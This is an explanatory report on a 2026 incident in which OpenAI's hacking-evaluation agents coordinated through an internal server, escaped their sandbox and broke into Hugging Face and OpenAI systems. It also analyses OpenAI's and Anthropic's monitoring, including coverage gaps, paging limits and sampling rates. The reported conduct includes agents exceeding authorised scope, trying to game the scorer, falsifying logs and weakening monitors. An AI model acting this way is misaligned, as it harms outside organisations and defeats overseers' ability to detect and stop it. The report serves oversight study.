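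The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must attack a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full capabilities, so it ran the test without the safeguards that block hacking in its public products. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to customers.

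Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August 2026. Times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run left a note for other agents on a shared server | No known sighting |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the notes and reaching the internet |
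| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator rights on the server | An alert led responders to the notes, and on-call staff advised that the test could go on |
| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents crashed the server | Responders found the administrator-level break-in and rebuilt the server, and OpenAI restarted the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up new message boards | No known alert |
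| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access without knowing whose agents they were |
| 16–17 July | Agents were probing OpenAI's own networks | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI asked whether it had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | Agents took control of part of OpenAI's research systems | An alert led OpenAI to its own agents and then to the link with Hugging Face |
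| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its role |
| 26 August | | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published their reports |

### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI meant the agents to be isolated from one another and, in many tasks, from the internet. But they could fetch software packages from an internal server running a program called Artifactory. On 12 May an agent left a note there asking other agents for a file it lacked. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board.

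The notes were on a server that OpenAI ran, and the transcripts contained the agents' reasoning about them. It is unclear whether a monitor read any of those sessions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account from the same day as the technical report, the company was monitoring many of its frontier training runs before the incident, but OpenAI does not specify whether those included these runs.

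In late May, more than six weeks before the attack, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI has not said which team it was or what the team did with the observation. Anyone with authority over the training run could have paused it, closed the route to the internet or asked for a search of other sessions. Delay mattered especially because the research model was in training while the message board existed. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded some agents for improvising ways to communicate, which probably made them more likely to do so during the tests.

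On Saturday 27 June, a cybersecurity tool alerted OpenAI to unusual scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The test did not call for messages between agents, though the advice is understandable up to a point because hacking tests set off security alarms. The agents had also gained administrator rights on the server on 26 June, which responders apparently did not discover until 5 July.

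By then the agents had used the server so heavily that it had stopped working. This time the responders found an account and software that agents had installed on it. They took the server offline, kept its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. This was a quick and fairly thorough response to a security hole. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible were not aware of the message board or its significance, although responders had identified it eight days earlier.

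OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. This was the easiest moment to intervene because the tests had already stopped. If whoever approved the restart had known that agents had been exchanging messages and reaching the internet for weeks, they could have required a monitor for the new sessions or held back the research model.

### The attack and its discovery

The agents were back on the internet shortly after midnight on 8 July, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. On 11 July they entered Hugging Face's systems, where they eventually ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's records covered these events too, but its account mentions no alert between the restart and 19 July.

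OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' chain of thought for signs of misaligned behaviour, and it used them on most of its internal coding work and many training runs. "These monitors did not run on the evaluations in this incident," OpenAI writes.

OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the safeguards that block hacking, because they would have kept the test from measuring the models' full ability. That reason does not apply to a read-only monitor, which could have examined the transcripts without changing what the agents did or how they scored.

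Choosing what the monitor should flag would have been harder. The agents had been assigned to hack, so a monitor for hacking would have flagged nearly every session. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's public safeguards would have classed the agents' ExploitGym output as unsafe, but this shows only that the safeguards can detect a hacking test. A useful monitor would have needed information about which systems the agents had permission to attack.

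Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its own records. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company did not know which model was behind them. It could therefore lock the agents out but could not ask their operator to stop them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents and said the company would contact anyone affected. Hugging Face had also gone to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

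On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. By then OpenAI had the agents' transcripts and Hugging Face had the traces the agents had left, but the companies did not compare this evidence until three days later. On 20 July Hugging Face told OpenAI that the traces included the name of an OpenAI server. It is not clear when Hugging Face had found that name.

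An alert about something else prompted the comparison. After 13 July, agents had turned to OpenAI's own research systems, and at 12:03 on Sunday 19 July the cybersecurity tool flagged unusual activity there. It was 5 a.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, and took control of one of the machines that ran the server.

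The next day, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had saved on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. OpenAI discovered its part in the attack because agents had also attacked OpenAI. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, the alert that started OpenAI's investigation would not have occurred, and Hugging Face might have had to trace the agents itself.

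OpenAI published its preliminary findings on 21 July, before it had found everything that was still running. By 23 July staff had reported that all work involving the research model's family had stopped, but OpenAI later found another version in use and shut it down on 29 July. A reliable inventory of models and the jobs using them should make it much quicker to find what is still running.

### The independent investigation

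Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research visited OpenAI three times between 29 July and 16 August. METR accepted free computing credits for the work but no payment. It published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day as OpenAI's reports.

The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' original reasoning. Most of the 1.2 million message board entries were fragments of files. The investigators sorted the entries into about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages, and left a few thousand items unclassified.

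For the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board, some of them already in the first set. The wider selection mattered because transcripts chosen for signs of an attack are a poor basis for estimating how many agents did not take part.

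Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so the investigators could not read them all. They had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading and checked selected passages themselves. These agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which contained some serious errors. One agent missed a large amount of data for an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. About 5% of the agents in the incident had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators about the rest.

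METR found that about 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

Most of the agents mainly hoped to learn at Hugging Face how the scoring program worked, rather than to find the answers to their tasks. They believed that this program would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained by cheating, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, the automated analysis found signs that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 were searching for solutions or other agents' transcripts. OpenAI's technical report puts more emphasis on the search for solutions, but many agents evidently had both aims.

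The most useful finding for oversight is that many agents wrote openly that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Very few stopped as a result, but a reviewer who opened even a handful of these sessions on 11 July would probably have seen that something was wrong.

The records also had gaps. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked the estimates against 20 exact times from OpenAI. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time. METR suspects that an outside process ended them but could not establish the cause, which a record of why each run ended would have shown. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone there had noticed the attack by then. METR also found that agents had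 falsified the record of some actions in about 7% of the transcripts, all in small and obvious tests. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read.

Other limits came from the terms of access. The investigators and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The investigators could not run the research model or search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, although METR says that nothing removed was important to its conclusions, apart from the redactions it points out. METR also admits that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of its drafting decisions.

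The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the origins of the behaviour in training and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. METR and Redwood Research therefore did not examine why the May sighting led to no effective response, or why on-call staff let the June run continue. METR had called for broader inquiries after incidents of this kind. According to the AI news site The Decoder, it wanted these inquiries, which could take weeks or months, to establish which safeguards were active and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the root causes.

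### Missing coverage or missed warnings

If the main problem was that some tests weren't monitored, OpenAI can largely solve it by monitoring them all. But if staff failed to pass on or act on what they already knew, more monitoring could produce more warnings that don't lead to action.

The evidence for a coverage failure is strongest for the period from 8 to 19 July. Hundreds of agents used a server run by OpenAI to discuss the attack, and no misalignment monitor was running on their transcripts. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came from monitoring networks, servers and accounts. Such monitoring can detect a network scan, but it is unlikely to reveal that agents have agreed to break into another company. OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it made this claim after using hindsight to improve its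 detection of this kind of behaviour.

Monitoring during training appears to have had a similar gap. OpenAI later reviewed the transcripts of a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that agents had probed their surroundings more often as training progressed, and that the more serious forms of unauthorised communication had risen sharply. Either no monitor had read those sessions at the time, or the monitors had missed the pattern, or nobody had acted on the monitors' findings.

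OpenAI could also have used its past test results to decide which sessions to watch first, starting with those on tasks that none of its models had ever solved. An agent with no legitimate way to finish a task has more reason to look for a way to cheat. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks were unsolved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

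Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report* emphasise the missed warnings instead, and the events before 7 July support that emphasis. People at OpenAI saw the message board in May and again in June, yet the leaders handling the July outage did not know about it. They could have learned of it without any new monitor. OpenAI accepts this criticism. Its technical report of 26 August says that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its shorter account, published the same day, says they "should have" and names weak escalation as a contributing cause.

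The June alert doesn't fit either explanation neatly. A tool raised it, people investigated, and the finding reached staff who could have recommended stopping the run, but they misjudged how serious it was. The responders were probably looking for an intruder, and once they traced the activity to a hacking test, they may have considered the matter explained. The messages might have worried a specialist in misaligned behaviour more than the scanning did.

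Monitoring alone might not have prevented the attack. If a monitor had flagged the new message board on 8 July, OpenAI's on-call staff might have let the test continue, as they had less than two weeks earlier when they saw agents exchanging messages in the same kind of test. If the earlier findings had reached whoever approved the restart, that person could have ordered the missing monitoring or kept the tests closed. The handling of warnings therefore looks like the more basic failure up to 7 July, while the lack of monitoring better explains why nobody at OpenAI then noticed the attack for eight days.

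This judgement relies on OpenAI's own account, which leaves out what the team in May told its superiors. If the team reported the sighting and a senior person dismissed it, the failure was in that person's decision rather than in the reporting.

OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, the responders in June would have had to stop the run if the alert had counted as severe, because the activity they found was real. The rule's effect therefore depends heavily on how OpenAI rates severity. OpenAI also plans a protocol that treats unauthorised coordination between agents as a possible trigger for escalation, covers reports from employees as well as monitors, and clarifies who may stop a run or approve its restart. In late August it was still developing parts of this protocol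 and reviewing how its staff had handled the earlier warnings.

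## OpenAI's monitoring of training, evaluation and internal use

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI described an expanded system for monitoring training, everyday internal use and tests like those behind the Hugging Face attack. The system looks for model behaviour that departs from the company's expectations, such as deceiving people, acting without authorisation or manipulating an evaluation. AI models and smaller programs do almost all the reading, in up to four layers, and one of them decides whether to alert a person.

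In August OpenAI listed monitoring as one of three safeguards, alongside alignment, which makes harmful actions less likely, and security measures, which limit what an AI system can reach. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September, OpenAI called alignment its primary lever and presented monitoring as a source of broad visibility. This fits the design of the monitoring system, which mostly reviews what agents have already done, while sandboxes and permissions restrict what they can do in the first place.

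### What the system covers

According to Diario TI, OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tools for models at least as capable as Astra. It monitors most workloads for other models that it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, an older model. It also monitors all internal Codex traffic.

OpenAI has quickly expanded the scope of its monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August the monitoring requirement applied to training and evaluations with tools for models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or higher. OpenAI extended it to every use of Astra with tools after concluding on 7 August that the model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. By 18 November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal deployments that used tools.

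One exception to "most workloads" is evaluations of weaker models such as GPT-6 Luna, for which OpenAI does not require monitoring, according to SMARTmania's Czech report *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring*. This saves money where a model is less able to do harm. But OpenAI has to judge a model's ability from tests, which may underestimate it. A weak model also doesn't always work alone. In July, agents running on two different models shared one message board.

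The focus on tools is easier to defend because a model that only answers questions can't open a file or contact a server. But it can still mislead an employee who asks it to interpret a safety test, and a record of tool calls would not show that.

A rule that monitors must read all Codex traffic does not ensure that they do. METR and Redwood Research tested an earlier version of the system in the summer. Diario TI reports their finding that about 10% of the Codex traffic meant for monitoring may have gone unexamined between May and July. The figure does not measure coverage in the October system, which OpenAI had since expanded, but it is a good reason to ask any company that claims full coverage how it checked.

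OpenAI has also found unmonitored workloads that its agents had started. It now plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of each category of workload and to terminate any workload that doesn't meet this requirement, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). If this works, a workload that nobody remembered to monitor will stop, and its owner will have a reason to find out why.

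A version of the system also covers customers' use of tools with models above OpenAI's critical threshold for cybersecurity. It covers these requests when they are made through the Responses API, one of the interfaces that programmers use to reach the models, but not through another, Chat Completions. OpenAI has promised some customers that it will not retain their data, so the monitor may have less context.

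The larger difference is that OpenAI does not routinely pass flagged cases from outside the company to its own reviewers. Where the system can intervene, it pauses the conversation and shows the user what it found, and a business customer can have alerts sent to its own security team. This protects customers' privacy, and the customer often knows best what the agent had permission to do. However, a customer who stops a misbehaving agent may have no reason to tell OpenAI, so OpenAI could miss a fault that many customers each see once.

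### A case on its way through the layers

OpenAI monitors its models in layers to save computing power. According to Help Net Security, monitoring in August needed an estimated 20% on top of the computing power used to run the monitored models.

Evaluations go through all four layers. In a hypothetical evaluation, an agent has to repair a database on one server. It can't find the backup it needs, so it connects to another team's server and copies a file from there.

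**Layer 0** screens the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it produces each word or part of a word. Small programs called activation probes detect patterns in these numbers that tend to go with worrying behaviour. OpenAI has tuned the probes to catch as many cases as possible, so they also raise false alarms that the later layers have to sort out. In the invented test, a probe might react when the agent turns to the other team's server.

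OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the next layer a random 5% of the traffic that they do not flag. This is a weak safeguard, because a session that the probes miss has only a 1 in 20 chance of being sent on. The sample is more useful for estimating how much the probes miss. If OpenAI samples whole sessions and finds two serious cases among them, it can estimate that the probes missed about 40, though with so few finds the true number could plausibly be 10 or 100. Sampling also helps with faults that recur. If the probes miss the same fault in 60 sessions, there is a 95% chance that the sample includes at least one of them, and the next layer may then detect the fault.

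Frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic skip Layer 0 and go straight to the next layer. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* attributes this to the sensitivity of the probes. Whatever the reason, these sessions get closer attention because they can be read without a probe flagging them first.

**Layer 1** is an AI model that reviews the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use, with the same context the agent had when it acted. In the invented test, the reviewer would see both the instruction naming one server and the connection to a different one. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes for frontier training and Codex.

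This layer depends partly on a model's written reasoning, and Astra's is less informative than that of earlier models. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes Astra's model card, which reports "a substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. The reviewer can still read Astra's commands and their results, but an odd-looking action is harder to judge without an explanation.

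The same problem makes one of OpenAI's encouraging results harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol did. Astra may well behave better, but if its reasoning gives a monitor less evidence, part of the drop could come from misaligned behaviour that the monitor no longer recognises. People can't separate these explanations by counting flags. They would have to look closely at a sample of unflagged sessions from both models.

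OpenAI also found that monitors running on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those running on GPT-5.6 Terra or GPT-5.6 Luna. It concedes that part of the advantage came from the monitor's instructions, which it had optimised for Sol.

**Layer 2** is an agent that investigates what the reviewer flagged. It can read the full session, look up the purpose of an evaluation, and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. In a hacking test, knowing the purpose helps the investigator work out which targets the agent being tested had permission to attack. In the invented case, the investigator would find that the test had nothing to do with the other team's server.

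OpenAI runs two kinds of investigator at this stage. A security investigator searches for incidents that may need someone to intervene, such as an agent that has left its sandbox or entered a system without authorisation. An alignment investigator searches for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate risk. For the copied file, the security investigator would check whether the agent still has access to the other server and what else it took. The alignment investigator would focus on why the agent treated its task as permission, and whether other agents reason the same way.

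If the other team's server had refused the connection, security staff might have had little to do, but the attempt would have been just as interesting to alignment researchers. An alignment investigator would also have had a reason to follow up on the messages between agents that OpenAI's responders saw in June.

The security investigator decides whether to alert a responder, while alignment reviewers compare reports from many cases to find serious failures and recurring patterns. That comparison is valuable but slow, so an urgent case could be delayed if it ends up with the researchers. If the comparison reveals that 50 agents are taking the same unauthorised action, someone still has to raise a security alert.

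**Layer 3** compares the transcript with evidence from outside the conversation, such as network logs, other data from the machines involved and information about earlier incidents. In the invented test, the transcript might mention one file while the network log shows a transfer much larger than that file. Network logs could also correct assessments like those in September that treated an agent's outgoing requests as a failed attempt.

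OpenAI uses Layer 3 for sensitive work, including internal Codex use, evaluations and reinforcement learning. For workloads that don't use Layer 3, the security investigator in Layer 2 can alert responders directly. These alerts may reach responders sooner, but they come from an investigator with less evidence.

### What happens to a flagged training session

When a monitor flags a training session, OpenAI leaves the model's reward unchanged and keeps the session in the training data. It decided against lowering the reward because it had found in earlier work that a model penalised for revealing misconduct in its reasoning may learn to hide the misconduct. The monitoring also runs asynchronously, so training continues during an investigation.

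This keeps the written reasoning more useful as evidence, but if an agent got a good grade by misbehaving, training will keep reinforcing that behaviour until a person changes the task, the grading or the run. The findings therefore have to reach someone who can make that change. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking misalignment flags during a training run to spot new behaviour, and using them to help decide whether to continue or modify the run. Such tracking might have shown the rise in unauthorised communication that OpenAI discovered only afterwards in a run behind the Hugging Face attack.

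### Whom an alert reaches, and when

OpenAI rates cases by severity. Help Net Security reports that only the highest rating, P0, immediately pages the security team. A page is an urgent message that on-call staff must answer at once, even at night. Where paging is on, high-priority security alerts usually reach members of the security and training teams within 15 minutes. Alerting both teams helps because security staff can trace an intrusion, and training staff know what the job was for and what would be lost by stopping it.

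In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. Responders then have another 30 minutes to rule out a likely breach of a critical security boundary or pause the activity. A real incident can therefore run for an hour after the first sign of trouble, even if everyone meets both limits.

Not every workload can page someone, however. The table combines NDTV Profit's account of the layers with Diario TI's account of paging.

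| Workload | Layers it passes through | Paging as of late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier reinforcement learning | 1, 2 and 3 | At any hour |
| Evaluations | 0, 1, 2 and 3 | Working hours only |
| Internal Codex traffic | 1, 2 and 3 | Switched off |
| Other monitored internal work | 0, 1 and 2, and also 3 if the work is sensitive | Working hours only |
| Outside use that the system covers | An adapted version | No routine alerts to OpenAI's reviewers |

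OpenAI says these limits are due to false alarms. Putting frontier training first makes sense, because OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment during training than afterwards. But the Hugging Face attack came out of evaluations, and alerts from evaluations can't page anyone at night or at the weekend.

OpenAI uses a model to review all internal Codex traffic and checks suspicious cases against network logs, which is as thorough as its monitoring gets. But in late October, nothing flagged in this traffic could trigger a page to staff, so the system in effect reviews it only after the event.

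Some critical alerts can already pause a workload automatically while people investigate, but otherwise an agent carries on if nobody responds. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. This would largely stop agents from carrying on when critical alerts go unanswered at weekends. However, the pager is off at night because of false alarms, and under the new rule those false alarms would stop harmless work overnight. OpenAI probably has to reduce them before it can apply the rule widely.

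A monitor can also detect a problem without its alert reaching anyone. During an internal coding task that The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* dates to 3 October, a monitor was still recording findings after its alerts to people had stopped. A developer can guard against this by regularly comparing the number of stored findings with the number of alerts people have received, and by sending test alerts that someone has to acknowledge.

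The path from the staff who respond to alerts up to senior decision-makers is less definite. According to OpenAI, each model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and again before external release. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Both bodies could use the monitors' findings, since a model that keeps triggering alerts in research is a poor candidate for wider access. But these reviews are separate from the response to individual alerts, and a committee that only reviews models may never learn if half the serious alerts arrived too late.

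### The September detection and the July replay

The best public evidence that the system works is its response to the escape from a training run on 20 September. The monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Nobody had staged this event or chosen it as a test. But it happened in frontier training, where monitoring is strictest and alerts can page someone at any hour, so the same speed is unlikely elsewhere.

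OpenAI's two-and-a-half-hour delay in halting the run is harder to explain, because its 30-minute rule for responders dates from August. Either OpenAI had not rated this alert as a likely breach of a critical boundary, or the responders overran the limit. In both cases, the monitor had already raised the alert. The planned automatic pause would address a slow response but not a low rating, because it applies only to alerts the system rates as critical. OpenAI resumed training of its most advanced models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

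OpenAI also replayed the agents' recorded behaviour from the July incident with its new monitors running. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have given its responders enough time to interrupt the agents. Diario TI points out that OpenAI ran the replay itself and that no independent validation has been published.

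A replay of this kind fairly tests only whether the monitors recognise behaviour that OpenAI has since studied in detail. They should, because the company improved them with this incident in mind. The replay doesn't show how many false alarms the same settings would have raised in other sessions that week, and those determine whether anyone takes an alert seriously. OpenAI also reported in August that agents were on the internet about three days before they entered Hugging Face's systems, so it is unclear which escape the 30 hours are counted from.

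The replay also can't show what people would have done. The breach happened on a Saturday, so an alert 30 hours earlier would have come on Thursday or Friday, and someone would probably have read it before the weekend. If the agents had escaped on a Saturday instead, an alert from an evaluation would have waited until Monday under the paging rules of late October. Staff might also have let the test continue, as they did in June.

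OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts, and it audits current internal traffic. However, Diario TI notes that OpenAI's description of the system gives no numerical detection rates. Such rates would be more informative than a single replay. Without them, outsiders can tell how fast the system was on two occasions but not how often it misses something.

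### The long-running model that OpenAI paused

On 20 July, the day OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own tests, it published its account of the long-running model it had paused after monitored internal use. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry, and during internal use it showed failures that OpenAI's evaluations had missed.

Agents got around a sandbox in both cases. But the long-running model had few users and its sessions were under review, so people who could withdraw it learned of its failures. OpenAI therefore had a working example of monitored internal use in the same months that it ran its riskiest tests without these monitors. It had apparently treated everyday use as the stage that needed monitoring, perhaps because sandboxed tests already seemed contained.

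An OpenAI employee who posts as roon described the paused model as well loved and said that taking it down set back the company's own acceleration. Staff who depend on a model have good reasons to want it back, so it helps if the person who decides on a pause doesn't have a project that the pause would delay.

The pause also came too late to keep the model's results private. The results it had posted on a public code site were an entry in a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. One of those came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which a company called Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest. This leak was harmless and even useful to others, but if the model had published a password, that would have been just as irreversible.

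OpenAI changed the model as well as the monitoring. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and that training this model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. An agent that has forgotten a restriction needs a different remedy from one that remembers it and violates it anyway, and a monitor that reads the whole session can more easily tell the two apart.

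The monitor that OpenAI added for this model alerts the user, who can let the work continue after a false alarm. In the October system, security alerts go to the security and training teams instead. A user can respond quickly and usually knows what the agent was supposed to do, but also wants the task finished and may not know that colleagues have seen the same behaviour that week. Alerting the user works well for a badly chosen command, but when an agent has left its sandbox, the alert should also go to a team responsible for the whole company.

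In one of OpenAI's reruns, the new safeguards missed an episode that the company rated low in severity. The model noticed that something it had been using was gone. Without a good reason, it began exploring other machines under its user's name and tried unsuccessfully to get into other employees' machines. The low rating is defensible because the attempt failed. But the employees whose machines the model tried to enter might have rated the episode higher, and a low rating can mean they never hear of it.

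Zvi Mowshowitz, in his Substack newsletter, thezvi, gave OpenAI credit for the pause but was troubled that a pause counted as good news. He warned that a developer who keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb". This criticism applies to tests that OpenAI builds from past failures, because a model can pass all of them and still fail in a new way. The random 5% sample and the alignment investigators are better suited to finding new kinds of failure, but they can do so only if the reviewing model recognises behaviour that nobody has described to it and a researcher has time to read what it finds.

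## Anthropic's after-the-fact review and risk reports

OpenAI's monitors can page someone during a frontier training run, whereas Anthropic's main system, as of the summer of 2026, reviewed agents' actions afterward. Models read stored transcripts, and researchers read a few of the cases the models flagged. Anthropic described the system in its second Risk Report, released on 14 August, which assesses how its models could contribute to a catastrophe. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the monitoring section at length, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary from the security blog rud.is, puts the section's sampling rates in a table.

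### What the monitors read

Anthropic described two monitors. Claude Opus 4.6 reads only a model's output, including its written reasoning. The newer Opus 4.8 also reads the prompt, so it can compare an agent's actions with its instructions. The last column of the table shows the calculated number of separate events of one kind that must happen before the monitor has at least a 50% chance of reading one of them.

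| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share it reads | Events for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with written reasoning, from the most common agent software | Output only | All | 1 |
| Other output with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% | 14 |
| Tool calls that might have a serious effect, from the most common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% | 3 |
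| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% | 347 |
| All traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02%, not consistently | 3,466 at best |

The coverage in the first row is less complete than it looks, because a monitor that reads only output can't always determine whether an agent was following orders. The output may show that an agent deleted a database but not that an engineer asked for this. The second monitor therefore also reads everything the first one flags. According to rud.is, about half of the text that common agent software produces reaches the second monitor at some point. That is well above 25%, probably because the prompt for each step repeats much of the session so far.

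Both monitors cover most employees, not all. Anthropic also leaves some non-coding work out of the monitoring, though it logs most of it.

The monitors look for severe violations of what the user wanted, deception of the user, sabotage, damage to Anthropic's security or to AI safety more broadly, and attempts to make an agent harder to observe. They also look for anything that contributes to any of the eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic has defined, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors.

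A second stage then filters out common false alarms and summarises what remains. It passes the most worrying cases to AI control researchers, who study how to limit the harm a misaligned model could do. The researchers read about 50 transcripts a week and escalate some.

The filter reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but thezvi points out that in two cases it also discarded most of the genuine ones. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* inferred that about 100,000 transcripts a week get flagged. If the filter cut that number by the same factor, about 540 would be left, and people would read roughly one in 11 of those. Losing genuine cases matters less if the losses are random, because a recurring problem would still get through eventually. If the filter keeps discarding the same kind of case, researchers can't correct the error by reading more of the transcripts that remain.

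In addition to offline monitoring, Anthropic has Opus 4.8 review proposed changes to its code, which can stop a fault before it enters the shared codebase.

The rates in the table are from the summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, dated 31 August, says that the company has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents. The company was also building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. The summer rates still matter because they applied, at least on paper, when the events below took place.

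### What a 0.2% sample can find

Suppose the sampling is random and the reviewer recognises every problem it reads. A single harmful event then has a 0.2% chance of coming to light. The chance that the sample misses it is 0.998. For *n* independent events the chance of missing all of them is 0.998 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of seeing at least one is

1 − 0.998ⁿ.

The chance of noticing at least one event is 2% for 10 events and 18% for 100. It passes 50% at 347 events and 95% at 1,497. If a model did something harmful once a week, Anthropic would need more than six and a half years to have an even chance of noticing.

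Reviewers also miss some of the serious cases they read. If the monitor and the filter together detect only half of them, the effective rate falls to 0.1%, and it takes 693 events to reach an even chance of detecting at least one.

The chance of seeing an event could be higher or lower than the formula gives. It could be higher if the 0.2% applies to single requests to a model instead of whole sessions. The monitor would then have a 33% chance of reading at least one request from an agent that makes 200, though that request may look ordinary even if it includes some of the earlier conversation. The chance could be lower because the formula assumes that the sampler makes a fresh random choice for each event. If 347 events all happen in a kind of work that the monitoring leaves out, the chance of seeing one is zero.

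As with OpenAI's random 5% sample, recurring faults are much easier to find than a single break-in. If the company ran 10 million sessions a week and one in 1,000 had a fault, a 0.2% sample would contain about 20 faulty sessions each week.

This distinction matters for Anthropic's safety argument. Anthropic separates pervasive misalignment, which appears across a broad range of situations, from misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. As thezvi summarises one step in the argument, a model that wanted to cause a catastrophe would have to think about it a lot, and monitors would catch it at least once. That is fairly persuasive for a tendency that appears in thousands of transcripts, but much less so for a model that does one very harmful thing in one unusual test. Anthropic is also less confident about this second kind of misalignment. thezvi would like every output, however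 harmless it looks, to have at least a small random chance of review. The 0.02% sample comes close to this, but Anthropic concedes that its coverage is inconsistent.

### Three break-ins during evaluations

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic said the incidents, which began in April, involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. The company began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day, after finding sessions in which Claude might have reached the internet.

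Members of Congress asked Anthropic about the delay. In a follow-up letter published by Representative Greg Casar's office, they noted that the review began two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure, and concluded that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. It is hard to prove that Anthropic would never have found them, since it widened its monitoring a month later and might have gone back over old sessions anyway. But the company failed to find the first break-in unprompted in the roughly three months it had to do so.

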